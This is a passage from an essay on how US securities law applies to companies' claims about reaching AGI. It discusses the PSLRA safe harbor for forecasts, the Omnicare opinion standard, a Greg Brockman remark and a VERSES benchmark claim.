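These accusations concerned the present or the past, and investigators could compare the claims with company records. A forecast of AGI by 2028 is much harder to challenge, because no record can yet show whether it is true. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 also protects public companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts. A company is generally protected if it identifies the statement as a forecast and includes meaningful warnings, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew it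 was false. The protection doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering, and it doesn't apply to enforcement actions by the SEC.

Opinions have some protection too. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about the documents companies file when they sell shares, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. An opinion can still be unlawful if the speaker didn't hold it or left out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. Greg Brockman's "For me personally, I do think we're there" is an opinion in this sense. If an investor sued over it, the court would have to decide what "there" meant, and the investor would have to show that Brockman didn't believe the statement or left out important facts, such as internal test results that suggested otherwise.

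VERSES's 2023 claim that its agents matched the best deep learning systems is closer to a statement of fact, because it could be checked against the company's own test results. The law therefore gives a cautious company some reason to speak vaguely about eras and feelings instead of committing to thresholds and scores. But a claimant who publishes a definition, a test and an honest result faces little risk under fraud law, even if she is wrong about AGI, because a plaintiff generally has to prove that she deceived people or was reckless about the truth.
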